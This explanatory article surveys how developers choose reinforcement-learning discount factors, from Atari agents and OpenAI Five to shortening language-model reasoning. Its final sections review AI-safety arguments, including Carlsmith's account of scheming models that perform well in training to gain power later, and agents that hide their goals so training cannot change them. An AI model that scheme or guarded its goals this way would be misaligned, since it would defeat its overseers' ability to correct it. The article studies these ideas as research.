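Agents with poor sensors may also benefit from a shorter horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each and merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. The Blackwell threshold, above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy, tended to fall as they merged more states. When all the states looked the same, an agent with γ = 0 did as well as any other, since its actions could not change what it would observe next.

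Lefebvre and Durand then used PPO to train agents to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, with γ set to 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 or 0.98. With accurate sensors, agents trained with the highest γ earned the most reward. With moderate sensor noise, agents with a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed to learn the task at any γ tested. They trained ten agents for each combination of γ and noise, but tested no γ between 0.73 and 0.98, where the best value might lie.

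Noise doesn't always favor a lower γ. In *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent adjusts a crystal's structure to reduce the forces on its atoms. A higher γ made learning more stable and gave better results when the agent explored with a lot of random noise, while a lower γ was better with little noise. The noise here affects how the agent acts, whereas in the previous experiment it affected what the agent observed.

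The best γ can also depend on the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of an optimization algorithm while it ran, and scored them on how long the algorithm took to solve a problem. Raising γ improved the score with two reward functions, especially on larger problems, but made it worse with a third.

Lowering γ can hurt performance in continuing tasks too. High discount factors usually did badly in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, with some exceptions. On a swimming task without resets, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increased the agents' advantage over a random policy, measured in average reward, about eightfold for two of the four algorithms. For another algorithm, the same change removed 89% of its advantage. A single γ would therefore be a poor choice for different algorithms, even on the same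 task.

In some comparisons, changing γ also changes another part of the method. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on mazes, and found that 0.99 had the highest average success rate. Its method also uses γ to set the length of the time spans it abstracts over. With γ = 0.995, the average span was 200 steps, as long as the recorded episodes in some of the datasets, so the method had to shorten many spans. This may account for part of the drop in success rate between 0.99 and 0.995.

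### Discounting to shorten a model's reasoning

Discounting can also encourage shorter outputs. Large reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each extra token (a word or part of a word) adds cost and delay. Developers often train these models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, a correct answer earns the same reward after 200 tokens as after 2,000.

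Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward for a response to

γ^K × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. With γ = 0.9999, for example, a correct answer earns 0.98 after 200 tokens and 0.95 after 500. They trained the models with group relative policy optimization, which generates several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response is correct and well formatted, they all score the same without discounting, so there is nothing to reinforce. With discounting, the shorter responses score above average and become more likely. A wrong answer earns nothing for correctness however short it is.

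They discounted only the reasoning tokens, not those needed for formatting or the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a test of grade-school math fell by about 0.5% to 1%, because the models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself. Without this penalty, the model can change too quickly, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. Shorter responses give the model less text to learn from, so the researchers generated more responses where necessary to keep the comparison fair.

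### Why a threshold matters for accuracy

If γ is too low, a model can get more reward by giving short answers that are more often wrong. Suppose a model has three possible policies. The first two are right 80% of the time, with 500 and 400 reasoning tokens per question, and the third is right 75% of the time with 200 tokens. The last three columns give the expected reward for correctness.

| Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
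|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 0.800 | 0.761 | 0.485 |
| 80% | 400 | 0.800 | 0.769 | 0.536 |
| 75% | 200 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.614 |

Without discounting, the first two policies tie. With γ = 0.9999, the model does best with the shorter of the two, and with γ = 0.999 it does best by giving up some accuracy. The best choice switches at a γ of about 0.9997.

Ayoub and colleagues use Blackwell optimality to generalize this. They prove that when a model can follow only finitely many policies, any policy that is best under a discount factor below 1 but close enough to it has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average. They take this as evidence against the view that shorter reasoning always reduces accuracy.

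The theorem doesn't guarantee that responses will get much shorter, because there may be no policy that gives shorter responses with the same accuracy. It also assumes that training finds the best policy. Their general formula for a safe γ is impractical for language models, which can write so many possible texts that the formula gives a value extremely close to 1. They recommend searching instead for the lowest γ that keeps training accuracy as high as it is without discounting.

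### Accuracy and length after training

They tested the method on four open models from 2024, which are small by current standards. They trained the two smaller models separately for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. They trained the two larger models on another collection of math problems and tested them on four other sets. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model gets right on its first response, and length is the average number of tokens in a response.

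| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discounting | Accuracy, discounting | Length, no discounting | Length, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
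| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened responses by between 13% and 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 points. The results for GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable, because they average three training runs and ten evaluations of each trained model. The apparent accuracy gains on other benchmarks are less certain. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points amounts to fewer than two problems. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning helps models generalize.

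How they chose γ also helps explain why accuracy held up. They tried several values, discarded any that made the model do worse in training than it did without discounting, and reported the remaining one that gave the shortest responses. In a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

The designers in this case do want the model to finish sooner, but they set γ as low as accuracy allowed, so it doesn't measure how much they value a saved token. A different model or set of problems would have led to a different γ even if their priorities had stayed the same. The shorter responses also don't show that the model prefers sooner rewards. Training made long reasoning less common within a single response, and a model could learn that as a habit of writing concisely, whatever its other goals.

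## What published systems set the discount factor to

Developers who just want a system to perform well still have to choose a value for γ, and their papers report what they chose and sometimes why. Most of the detailed accounts concern video games, where the developers want a high score or a win, and neither goal involves discounting.

### A horizon of seven seconds in Atari games

An Atari 2600 game runs at about 60 frames per second, and agents usually choose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 decisions, which is about 7 seconds. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) let each episode last up to 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions, and scored agents on undiscounted points.

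| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | Weight of a reward 30 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 seconds | 0.0001 | about 10⁻¹¹⁸ |
| 0.995 | 13 seconds | 0.01 | about 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 0.9999 | 11 minutes | 0.91 | 0.07 |

A short horizon does little harm in a game with frequent rewards, because an agent that always plays the next few seconds well can still build up a large total. In Skiing, however, the only reward comes at the end, as a penalty proportional to the total time. The player has to pass through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds.

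With γ = 0.99, discounting reverses the aim of this game, because an agent that maximized discounted return would ski slowly to put off the penalty. Discounted to the start of the run, a penalty of 30 after 30 seconds is about 0.33, while a penalty of 40 after 40 seconds is about 0.10. Skiing more slowly reduces the discounted penalty whenever a run lasts longer than the effective horizon, because discounting then shrinks the penalty faster than the extra time increases it. With γ = 0.9999, the two discounted penalties are about 28.7 and 37.7, so the faster run is better.

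Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that an existing agent, R2D2, could beat the human benchmark at Skiing with γ = 0.9999. But when they used that value for every game, learning became very unstable and final scores fell. The designers wanted a high total score in every game, but no single training discount worked well for all of them.

### Choosing γ by the undiscounted score

DeepMind's Agent57 uses a single network to learn 32 policies, each with its own γ and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policy with no bonus uses γ = 0.9999, and the one with the largest bonus uses 0.99. The developers gave the exploring policies shorter horizons because the bonus arrives much more often than game points.

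Before each episode, a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, picks one of the 32 policies. Afterward, it records the undiscounted score. It favors policies that have a high recent average score or that it has rarely tried lately. While collecting training data, it also picks at random about half the time. It uses only recent episodes because the policies keep changing as the network learns. During evaluation, it picks the policy with the highest average score.

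The bandit therefore chose γ based on returns evaluated with a discount of 1. Its choice also varied between games and over time. In Skiing, it soon settled on a high γ. In Hero, it mostly chose a low γ with a large exploration bonus throughout training. In Beam Rider and several other games, it started with low values of γ and moved to higher ones as training progressed.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play, to pass it in Skiing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this slow progress to a high discount factor, which makes returns noisier.

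Agent57 ties each γ to a particular bonus, so we can't tell from its choices how much γ matters by itself. Better evidence comes from a version of R2D2 with no bonuses, where letting a bandit choose γ raised the number of games in which it beat the human benchmark from 52 to 54.

### Learning γ by gradient

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust γ continuously during training. Their algorithm updates the agent using the current γ. It then tests the updated agent on different data, using a fixed reference discount γ′, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ in the update would have given a better result.

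In the simplest case, the algorithm learns the value of a state. Suppose it values a state at 5, and the agent moves from there to a state valued at 10 without receiving a reward. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 9, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 5.4. With γ = 0.91, the estimate would rise to 5.41.

Suppose that a second trial from the same state gives a return of 12 under the reference discount γ′ = 1. The estimate of 5.4 is too low, so a higher γ would have brought it closer to the return. The derivative of the squared error with respect to γ is −2 × (12 − 5.4) × 1 = −13.2, and with a step size of 0.001 the algorithm raises γ from 0.9 to about 0.913. If the second return had been 3, the algorithm would have lowered γ to about 0.895.

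In one demonstration, Xu and colleagues let γ differ between states. The states alternated between a reliable reward of 0.1 and a random reward that averaged zero but was usually much larger in magnitude. Although the measure of success was undiscounted (γ′ = 1), the algorithm learned a high γ for the states with the reliable reward and a low γ for the noisy ones, because discounting kept noise out of its estimates.

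Xu and colleagues then applied the method to IMPALA, another Atari agent from DeepMind. The original version used γ = 0.99, but they found by tuning it by hand that 0.995 worked considerably better. The table gives the median score over 57 games, on a scale where 0% matches random play and 100% matches the human benchmark. Where the algorithm learned γ, the second column gives the reference discount γ′.

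| How each game began | Discount | Score with γ fixed | Score with γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a position from human play | 0.99 | 144% | 233% |
| At a position from human play | 0.995 | 212% | 268% |
| After some idle moves | 0.99 | 192% | 281% |
| After some idle moves | 0.995 | 257% | 276% |

Raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995, which lengthens the horizon from about 7 seconds to 13, added more than 60 points to the median score. Learning γ added more in every row. The gain depended on giving the network the current γ as an input, because otherwise its value estimates lag behind as γ changes. Without that input, the median with γ′ = 0.995 was 183% when games started from human positions, below the 212% for a fixed γ.

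The designers still have to choose γ′. Xu and colleagues say it should ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective, but that in practice developers pick a reasonable value. They add that γ′ could even give a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps spanning many episodes.

### How OpenAI Five's horizon grew

OpenAI Five is the clearest case of developers deliberately lengthening the horizon. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game.

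The increase in γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 that OpenAI reported in 2018 came from an early training run. The run that produced the final system began at the end of June 2018 and raised γ further. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its effective horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds of game time, which corresponds to an increase in γ from about 0.9978 to about 0.99984.

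At the start of a 20,000-step game, this change raised the weight of a reward for winning from about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 0.04. OpenAI Five also received earlier rewards for things like collecting resources and killing opponents. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) explains the very high γ as a way to put more weight on destroying towers and winning, and less on such short-term gains.

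Other time spans in the training were much shorter. Each update traced the network's memory back through only 16 steps, about 2 seconds, and the machines playing the games sent back data in segments of about 34 seconds. The critic made the long horizon possible by predicting, at the end of each segment, the value of all the later rewards. Judging by segment length alone would therefore badly underestimate how far ahead the rewards that shaped the agent lay.

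Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon. They took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon, continued its training with several different horizons, and measured how often each version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, with shrinking gains, up to the longest they tried, in the range of 6 to 12 minutes. They conclude that the algorithm could assign credit over that length of time. The win rates support this, but they don't establish that the agent planned 12 minutes ahead, since better estimates of future reward could also improve decisions about the next minute.

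Yet Berner and colleagues list the increase in horizon from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that were ultimately unimportant. They trained a second system, Rerun, using the final version of the game and network from the start, and raised its horizon from three minutes to six. They planned to raise it to 14, but stopped when Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had a 14-minute horizon. Rerun's success shows that developers with the same goal can succeed with quite different discount factors, though it doesn't show that six minutes is the better choice, because Rerun had other advantages.

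### The settings side by side

The table assumes 15 decisions a second for Atari and 7.5 for Dota 2. An arrow means that γ changed during training.

| System | Year | γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in time | Scored on | Stated reason for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, original | 2018 | 0.99 | 100 | 7 s | Game score | None in Xu and colleagues |
| IMPALA, retuned | 2018 | 0.995 | 200 | 13 s | Game score | Scored considerably better |
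| IMPALA, meta-gradient | 2018 | Learned | Varies | Varies | Game score | Adapts to the game and stage of training |
| R2D2, high-γ version | 2020 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11 min | Game score | Delayed rewards, as in Skiing |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 0.99 to 0.9999, chosen by bandit | 100 to 10,000 | 7 s to 11 min | Game score | Different games need different horizons |
| OpenAI Five, early run | 2018 | 0.998 → 0.9997 | 500 → 3,333 | 67 s → 7 min | Wins | Longer half-life for future rewards |
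| OpenAI Five, final run | 2018–19 | 0.9978 → 0.99984 | 450 → 6,300 | 1 → 14 min | Wins | More weight on winning than on short-term gains |
| Rerun | 2019 | 0.9993 → 0.9996 | 1,350 → 2,700 | 3 → 6 min | Wins | Simplified version of the earlier schedule |

All of these systems discount rewards in training, but their scores are undiscounted. Most of the stated reasons for choosing a discount factor concern performance. The reason given for OpenAI Five's final run comes closest to describing what the developers wanted the agent to care about, but it is a reason to discount less.

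### One network with many discount factors

Agent57's network can act with any of 32 policies, so it has no single training discount. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* describes a simpler case of the same problem. William Fedus and colleagues modified Rainbow, an Atari agent, so that one network estimates the value of each action under many discount factors at once. Most of the network is shared, and each discount factor has a small output layer, called a head, that turns the shared features into values.

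A weighted average of these heads can also approximate the value of an action under hyperbolic discounting, even though each head discounts at a constant rate. This works because the average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight with k = 1. For example, a reward three steps away has an average weight of 1/4.

An agent that acted on the hyperbolic average beat ordinary Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a version that learned the same heads but acted on values with constant discounting. With three training runs per game, they found no significant difference between the two versions. They conclude that the improvement came from learning about many horizons rather than from acting on a particular kind of discounting, probably because learning about many horizons gives the shared part of the network more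 useful features.

It is hard to say which of these discount factors would be the agent's own preference. At the earlier fork, the agent can get a reward of 1 on the left now or 3 on the right in 50 steps. The right path has a value of 0.65 under the head with γ = 0.97, 1.82 under the head with γ = 0.99, and 3/51, or about 0.06, under the hyperbolic average with k = 1. The agent goes right if it acts on the head with γ = 0.99 and left if it acts on the other head or the average. Engineers could switch between these rules after training without changing anything the network has learned.

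The heads are probably best described as containing predictions, so only the rule that turns predictions into actions could give the whole system a time preference. In a similar case, Berner and colleagues added small networks to OpenAI Five that predicted whether a hero (a Dota 2 character) would soon help destroy an enemy building, and gave those predictions a separate discount with a two-minute horizon. They prevented the training of these predictors from altering the rest of the network, so although the two-minute discount was part of the trained system, it had no effect on how the heroes fought.

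### Discount settings in language-model training

In reinforcement learning for language models, each step is often a token, and the reward often arrives only when the response is complete. Discounting per token then acts mainly as a penalty on length, and Ayoub and colleagues used it to shorten reasoning. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens would count for about two billionths of its full value, which is a reason to set γ to 1 if only correctness matters.

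Group-relative methods, like the one that Ayoub and colleagues adapted, have no γ in their basic form. They give every token in a response the same credit, which amounts to γ = 1 within the response. Neither omitting γ nor setting it to 1 determines where the sum of rewards stops. In these methods it stops when the response or task ends, so training doesn't have an unlimited horizon.

When a model works on a task over many turns, such as by running commands and reading the results, developers can discount per turn instead of per token. With γ = 0.95 per turn, a reward for success nine turns later counts for 63% of its full value, however many tokens the model writes in between.

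Companies with closed models rarely publish the discount factors they use in training, so for most widely used commercial systems, outsiders can't even try to infer the model's goals from them.

### How developers arrived at the published values

The published values come from a search for what worked. Berner and colleagues are unusually open about this. They couldn't practically test each change in a separate experiment, so they tried changes to γ and other settings during the main run, often when progress had stalled, keeping those that helped and reversing others. They say they set many details "for historical reasons" or after preliminary tests, and don't claim the final settings were optimal.

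This selection makes it difficult to infer from a low γ what horizon a designer wanted. A team that wanted a horizon of an hour, but found that training failed with anything above a minute, would publish the shorter value, usually without reporting the failed attempts. The R2D2 results with γ = 0.9999 are an exception, because they show developers trying a long horizon and rejecting it as a general setting because of instability. A high γ may also appear in a paper because it happened to work, as the 14-minute horizon did, and not because the task required it.

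The scoring rules are better evidence of what the designers wanted, but even a designer who knows both the score and γ may not know what an agent is trying to do. Berner and colleagues say this is often hard to infer. A hero attacking a tower might be carrying out a plan to destroy it or just doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. They used two-minute predictors to try to find out. In one game against the world champions, the predicted chances that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell back to zero when opponents chased them away.

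These predictions suggest that the network had information about what its heroes would do, though a system can predict its own behavior without having planned it. The final agent used resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. That could look like impatience in an agent with a 14-minute horizon, but it could equally be good strategy, since the agent beat the world champions, or a habit it picked up from the extra rewards.

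## Arguments about what a training horizon does to an agent's goals

A system's behavior often leaves its aims unclear, so people also try to infer them from how developers trained it. Several writers on AI safety argue that training that counts only rewards within the next minute need not produce an agent that cares only about the next minute, although that seems the natural result. Others reply that training tends to remove long-term goals, because an agent that pursues them will sometimes give up reward.

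### What the updates leave open

The argument against the inference starts from the fact that γ shapes the training updates but need not appear in the finished policy. After training with a policy gradient method, developers can discard both the critic and γ. Exceptions include agents that act by comparing learned values, and the Atari agent that Xu and colleagues gave γ as an input.

The next premise is that many different goals can earn the same reward in training. Suppose developers train two agents to collect as many gold coins as they can in ten minutes. One might want coins within the ten minutes, and the other might want coins over all time. If nothing the agents do in training affects how many coins they get afterward, both will collect coins as fast as they can, so their returns will be equal for any γ.

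The rewards therefore cannot favor either goal. Which one the agent ends up with must depend on something else, such as the network's initial parameters, what it learned first, or how easily gradient descent reaches each goal.

This conclusion doesn't make long-term goals likely, because gradient descent could still produce the ten-minute goal in 99 runs out of 100 for reasons unrelated to reward. The argument assumes that the two goals never lead to different actions in training, and much of the disagreement is about how often they would.

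### Turner's argument that agents do not pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He also argues that we shouldn't read a reward function as a statement of how good different outcomes are, because rewards work by changing the network.

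In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as a tendency to grab trash when it is in view. Later the AI learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its past rewards strengthened thoughts about trash, not reward. Pressing the button would also turn it into a system that presses buttons and no longer picks up trash.

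γ determined how much credit this AI's actions received for later rewards. If Turner is right, γ is not the rate at which the AI discounts clean rooms. The AI's goal concerns trash, and nothing in the update rule requires it to discount future trash at the same rate.

Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, which would tie the agent's behavior closely to the reward and to γ. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical agents leave many possibilities unexplored, including ways of seizing their own reward.

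In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the environment. This restriction matters because a program that searches possible futures for the one with the highest discounted reward does pursue discounted reward, and its γ describes how it trades off sooner and later rewards. Turner thought the main lessons would carry over to other methods, but he had not analyzed what happens when developers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, as they now do with most leading systems.

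### Whether selection for reward produces reward-seekers

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at genetic fitness. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favors an agent that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward.

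Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. If an agent understands the world well and chooses actions it predicts will be rewarded, he expects it to outperform one that just tries to complete the task, so gradient descent would tend to select it over time. He also considers human motivation weak evidence, because the brain seems to do much more than search for behavior that earns a high reward.

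Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that the reward-seeker might have an advantage. When people rate an AI's work, their ratings almost always differ a little from the intended goal, so the AI can nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied that regularization and other details of the algorithm can still favor a policy that earns slightly less. Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim to say that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

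Byrnes's version seems easier to defend, and it is enough to show that γ does not determine an agent's preferences. Christiano's argument does not show otherwise, because an agent that seeks reward could want it for the current answer, for the rest of training or for as long as it exists, and these goals often lead to the same action.

Researchers also use reward to compare finished agents, and they keep the methods and settings that score best. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a collection of arguments about how agents could come to care about what happens after an episode, treats this tuning as a weak outer layer of selection and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter. If it does shape agents' goals, it probably favors performance over the full episode rather than over the horizon implied by γ, because researchers usually score whole episodes without discounting.

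### Carlsmith on where an episode ends

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the episode ends, so the argument depends on what counts as an episode.

Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the stretch of time after an action in which its consequences can affect the updates. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, this stretch could not exceed six months, because no update could reflect anything later, and it could be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two differ if, for example, an agent can lose one game in a way that makes the next one easier and the algorithm gives it credit for the second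 game. The incentivized episode then covers both games.

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards without ending the incentivized episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps after an action has almost no influence on the update, but it is still inside the incentivized episode.

A reader of the report objected in a published comment that the concept is confused, because its definition specifies which events can influence the updates but not which concerns the updates will encourage. Suppose developers could read a network's goals from its internal activity and rewarded it for caring about the next century. Every update would depend on something that had just happened, but training would push the network toward a very long-term goal.

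Carlsmith discusses a more practical case, in which developers reward short-term actions that they expect to raise a company's long-term profit. If the AI comes to care about long-term profit, he counts this as a beyond-episode goal, because no update depended on the profit itself. The objection that the word "incentivized" is misleading here seems right. But it doesn't help someone who wants to infer short-term goals from short episodes, since it identifies another way for long-term goals to arise.

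### Goals without a time limit

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting beyond-episode goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If developers give a model five minutes to solve each math problem, it may learn to want the problem solved. The five-minute limit restricts what it can do in training, but doesn't make it indifferent to whether someone solves the problem later. *Non-myopia stories* makes a related argument from simplicity. Its example is an AI that developers reward each day for the stamps it collected that day. "Maximize stamps" is a simpler goal than "maximize stamps until 11:59 pm today," and training may favor simpler goals.

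However, a goal can be short-term without mentioning a time. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model's goal is to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer leads to. This goal is as simple as wanting a problem solved, and it ends with the answer. So the argument from simplicity is stronger for goals about the state of the world than for goals about the agent's own conduct.

Carlsmith also distinguishes calendar time from "model time," which a model might measure in simulated steps, tokens or clicks. Suppose a model learns to finish every task within 100 clicks, which takes five minutes in training. If it later works for someone who approves one click a day, the same limit would give it more than three months. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about which kind of time applies makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if something limits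 it in calendar time.

The same problem affects γ, because it applies per step. Even if an agent adopted its training discount of 0.97 as a preference, the weight it gave to future rewards would halve about every 23 seconds with one-second steps and every five months or so with one-week steps.

A long-term goal could also appear late in training. A model might begin with various habits and impulses that favor collecting coins, then reflect on them and adopt the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. Similarly, some people have adopted very long-term goals after thinking about ethics. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, because many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term aims.

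### Myopic training and myopic cognition

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training credits each action only with immediate or very near reward, while myopic cognition is a property of how the agent thinks. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. The post also describes ways an agent whose own preferences give no weight to future reward (γ = 0) might still act for the future.

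In its main example, an agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent that believes its past versions reason exactly as it does should not press, even if it cares only about the current episode and so apparently has reason to press every time. Its past versions probably made the same choice it makes now, so its total for this episode is probably −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains.

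Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose instead that pressing the button takes 10 points from every version of the agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to already being past that step expects 1 − 10p points from pressing, which is negative if p is above 10%. An agent could also have the goal of not pressing the button, which involves no concern for the future.

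A commenter on the post argues that current policy gradient methods work against such reasoning in agents that seek reward. In similar games, these methods reinforce whichever action earns more in the current episode, so they would teach the agent to press. This is a reason to expect that agents trained in such situations won't cooperate across episodes. The commenter is less confident that the effect of this training would last, because long-term values might prevail once an agent reasons at length.

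### Six routes to long-term behavior

*Non-myopia stories* lists six ways the stamp collector could come to act for later days, even though its reward depends only on today's stamps.

| Route | What happens to the stamp collector |
|---|---|
| Simulation | It imitates a person who has long-term plans |
| Simplicity | It learns to want stamps, with no date attached |
| Meta-learning | An outer process copies the agents that collected the most stamps over many days |
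| Trade | Someone gives it stamps today in return for a payment it must arrange for tomorrow |
| Forecasts in the reward | A judge scores its work by predicted future benefits, and it learns to plan for those benefits |
| Deception | It starts to care about the future, and collects more stamps now so that training won't change its goal |

Some of these routes are stronger evidence than others against inferring that an agent trained on a short horizon has only short-term goals. With meta-learning or forecasts in the reward, the training signal reflects later events or predictions about them, so the training horizon only appears short. Krueger and colleagues showed the effect of meta-learning in experiments. Trade changes what the agent does without giving it a long-term goal. Only simulation, simplicity and deception would give a long-term goal to an agent whose training signal is short-term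 in every respect.

The deception route is the least intuitive. Suppose training rewards stamps of every color, but the collector wants only blue ones, so it passes up the others and loses reward. If it also cared about having blue stamps in the future, it might collect every color during training to keep training from changing its goal, and its reward would rise. Gradient descent could therefore favor the longer horizon.

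Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could easily make this change, because it works by small adjustments, each of which has to increase the reward. If the collector's horizon grew from one day to two while training still had months to run, hiding its goal would gain it nothing, so the reward would not rise. He compares this to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the connection strengths in his brain would make him care mostly about the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule the change out, because people have poor intuitions about which changes are possible in a network with a huge number of parameters.

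Some commenters on *Non-myopia stories* were more skeptical about long-term goals. One noted that many people expect short-term goals by default, because nothing in training rewards the model for caring about later episodes. Another expected the training to produce an agent that repeats whatever led to stamps in the past, without planning. A third replied that training would favor an agent that can plan, because it would adapt faster and collect more stamps. This disagreement matters because only an agent that plans ahead has a horizon.

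### How training works against long-term goals

Carlsmith also explains the main reason to doubt that beyond-episode goals will arise. The updates do not directly encourage them, and they penalize any such goal that leads the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a math problem but calculates that writing a letter urging the world to work on the problem would make someone more likely to solve it eventually. The model gets no reward for the letter, so the update makes this behavior less likely.

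The strength of the penalty depends on how often such choices occur. Suppose an agent normally collects 50 coins per episode, and in some episodes it can give up 5 of them to secure 1,000 coins after the episode ends. If one episode in ten includes this trade, an agent that wants coins over all time loses 0.5 coins per episode on average, and training has many chances to correct the goal. If one episode in a million includes it, the average loss is 0.000005 coins and the goal could easily persist. Even without such trades, the goal may slightly reduce the agent's reward, because effort used to think about the distant future isn't available for the task.

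Developers can raise the penalty through adversarial training, which presents an agent with situations that might expose a fault. They could offer the coin collector this trade in every episode and train it to refuse. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism, but only while the model lacks situational awareness, an understanding that it is an AI in training and of how that training works. A model with this understanding that wants coins over all time might refuse the trade so that training doesn't change its goal. It would then behave just like a model that wants coins only within the episode.

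An agent that stops accepting the trade because of the penalty may have acquired a shorter horizon, or it may only have learned to turn down that kind of offer. Carlsmith raises the related worry that training can leave in place goals that slightly reduce reward, unless the tests are thorough and varied.

A low discount factor also supports this side of the argument because it limits what training can teach. Suppose an action has no immediate effect but produces a reward of 10 after 500 steps. With γ = 0.97, its advantage is about 0.0000024. If the reward at each step has independent noise with a variance of 1, it would take around three trillion trials for the uncertainty in the estimated advantage to become as small as the advantage itself. With γ = 0.999, the advantage is about 6.1 and 14 trials would be enough. If the action also carried even a small immediate penalty, such as 0.01, training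 with γ = 0.97 would teach the agent to avoid it.

An agent that learns only through reinforcement learning with a low discount factor will probably not become good at very long plans, whatever its goals. This conclusion is weaker for language models because, before reinforcement learning begins, they have already learned from text written by people who make plans lasting years. A low discount factor would not teach such a model long-term planning, but it would not necessarily remove an ability the model already has.

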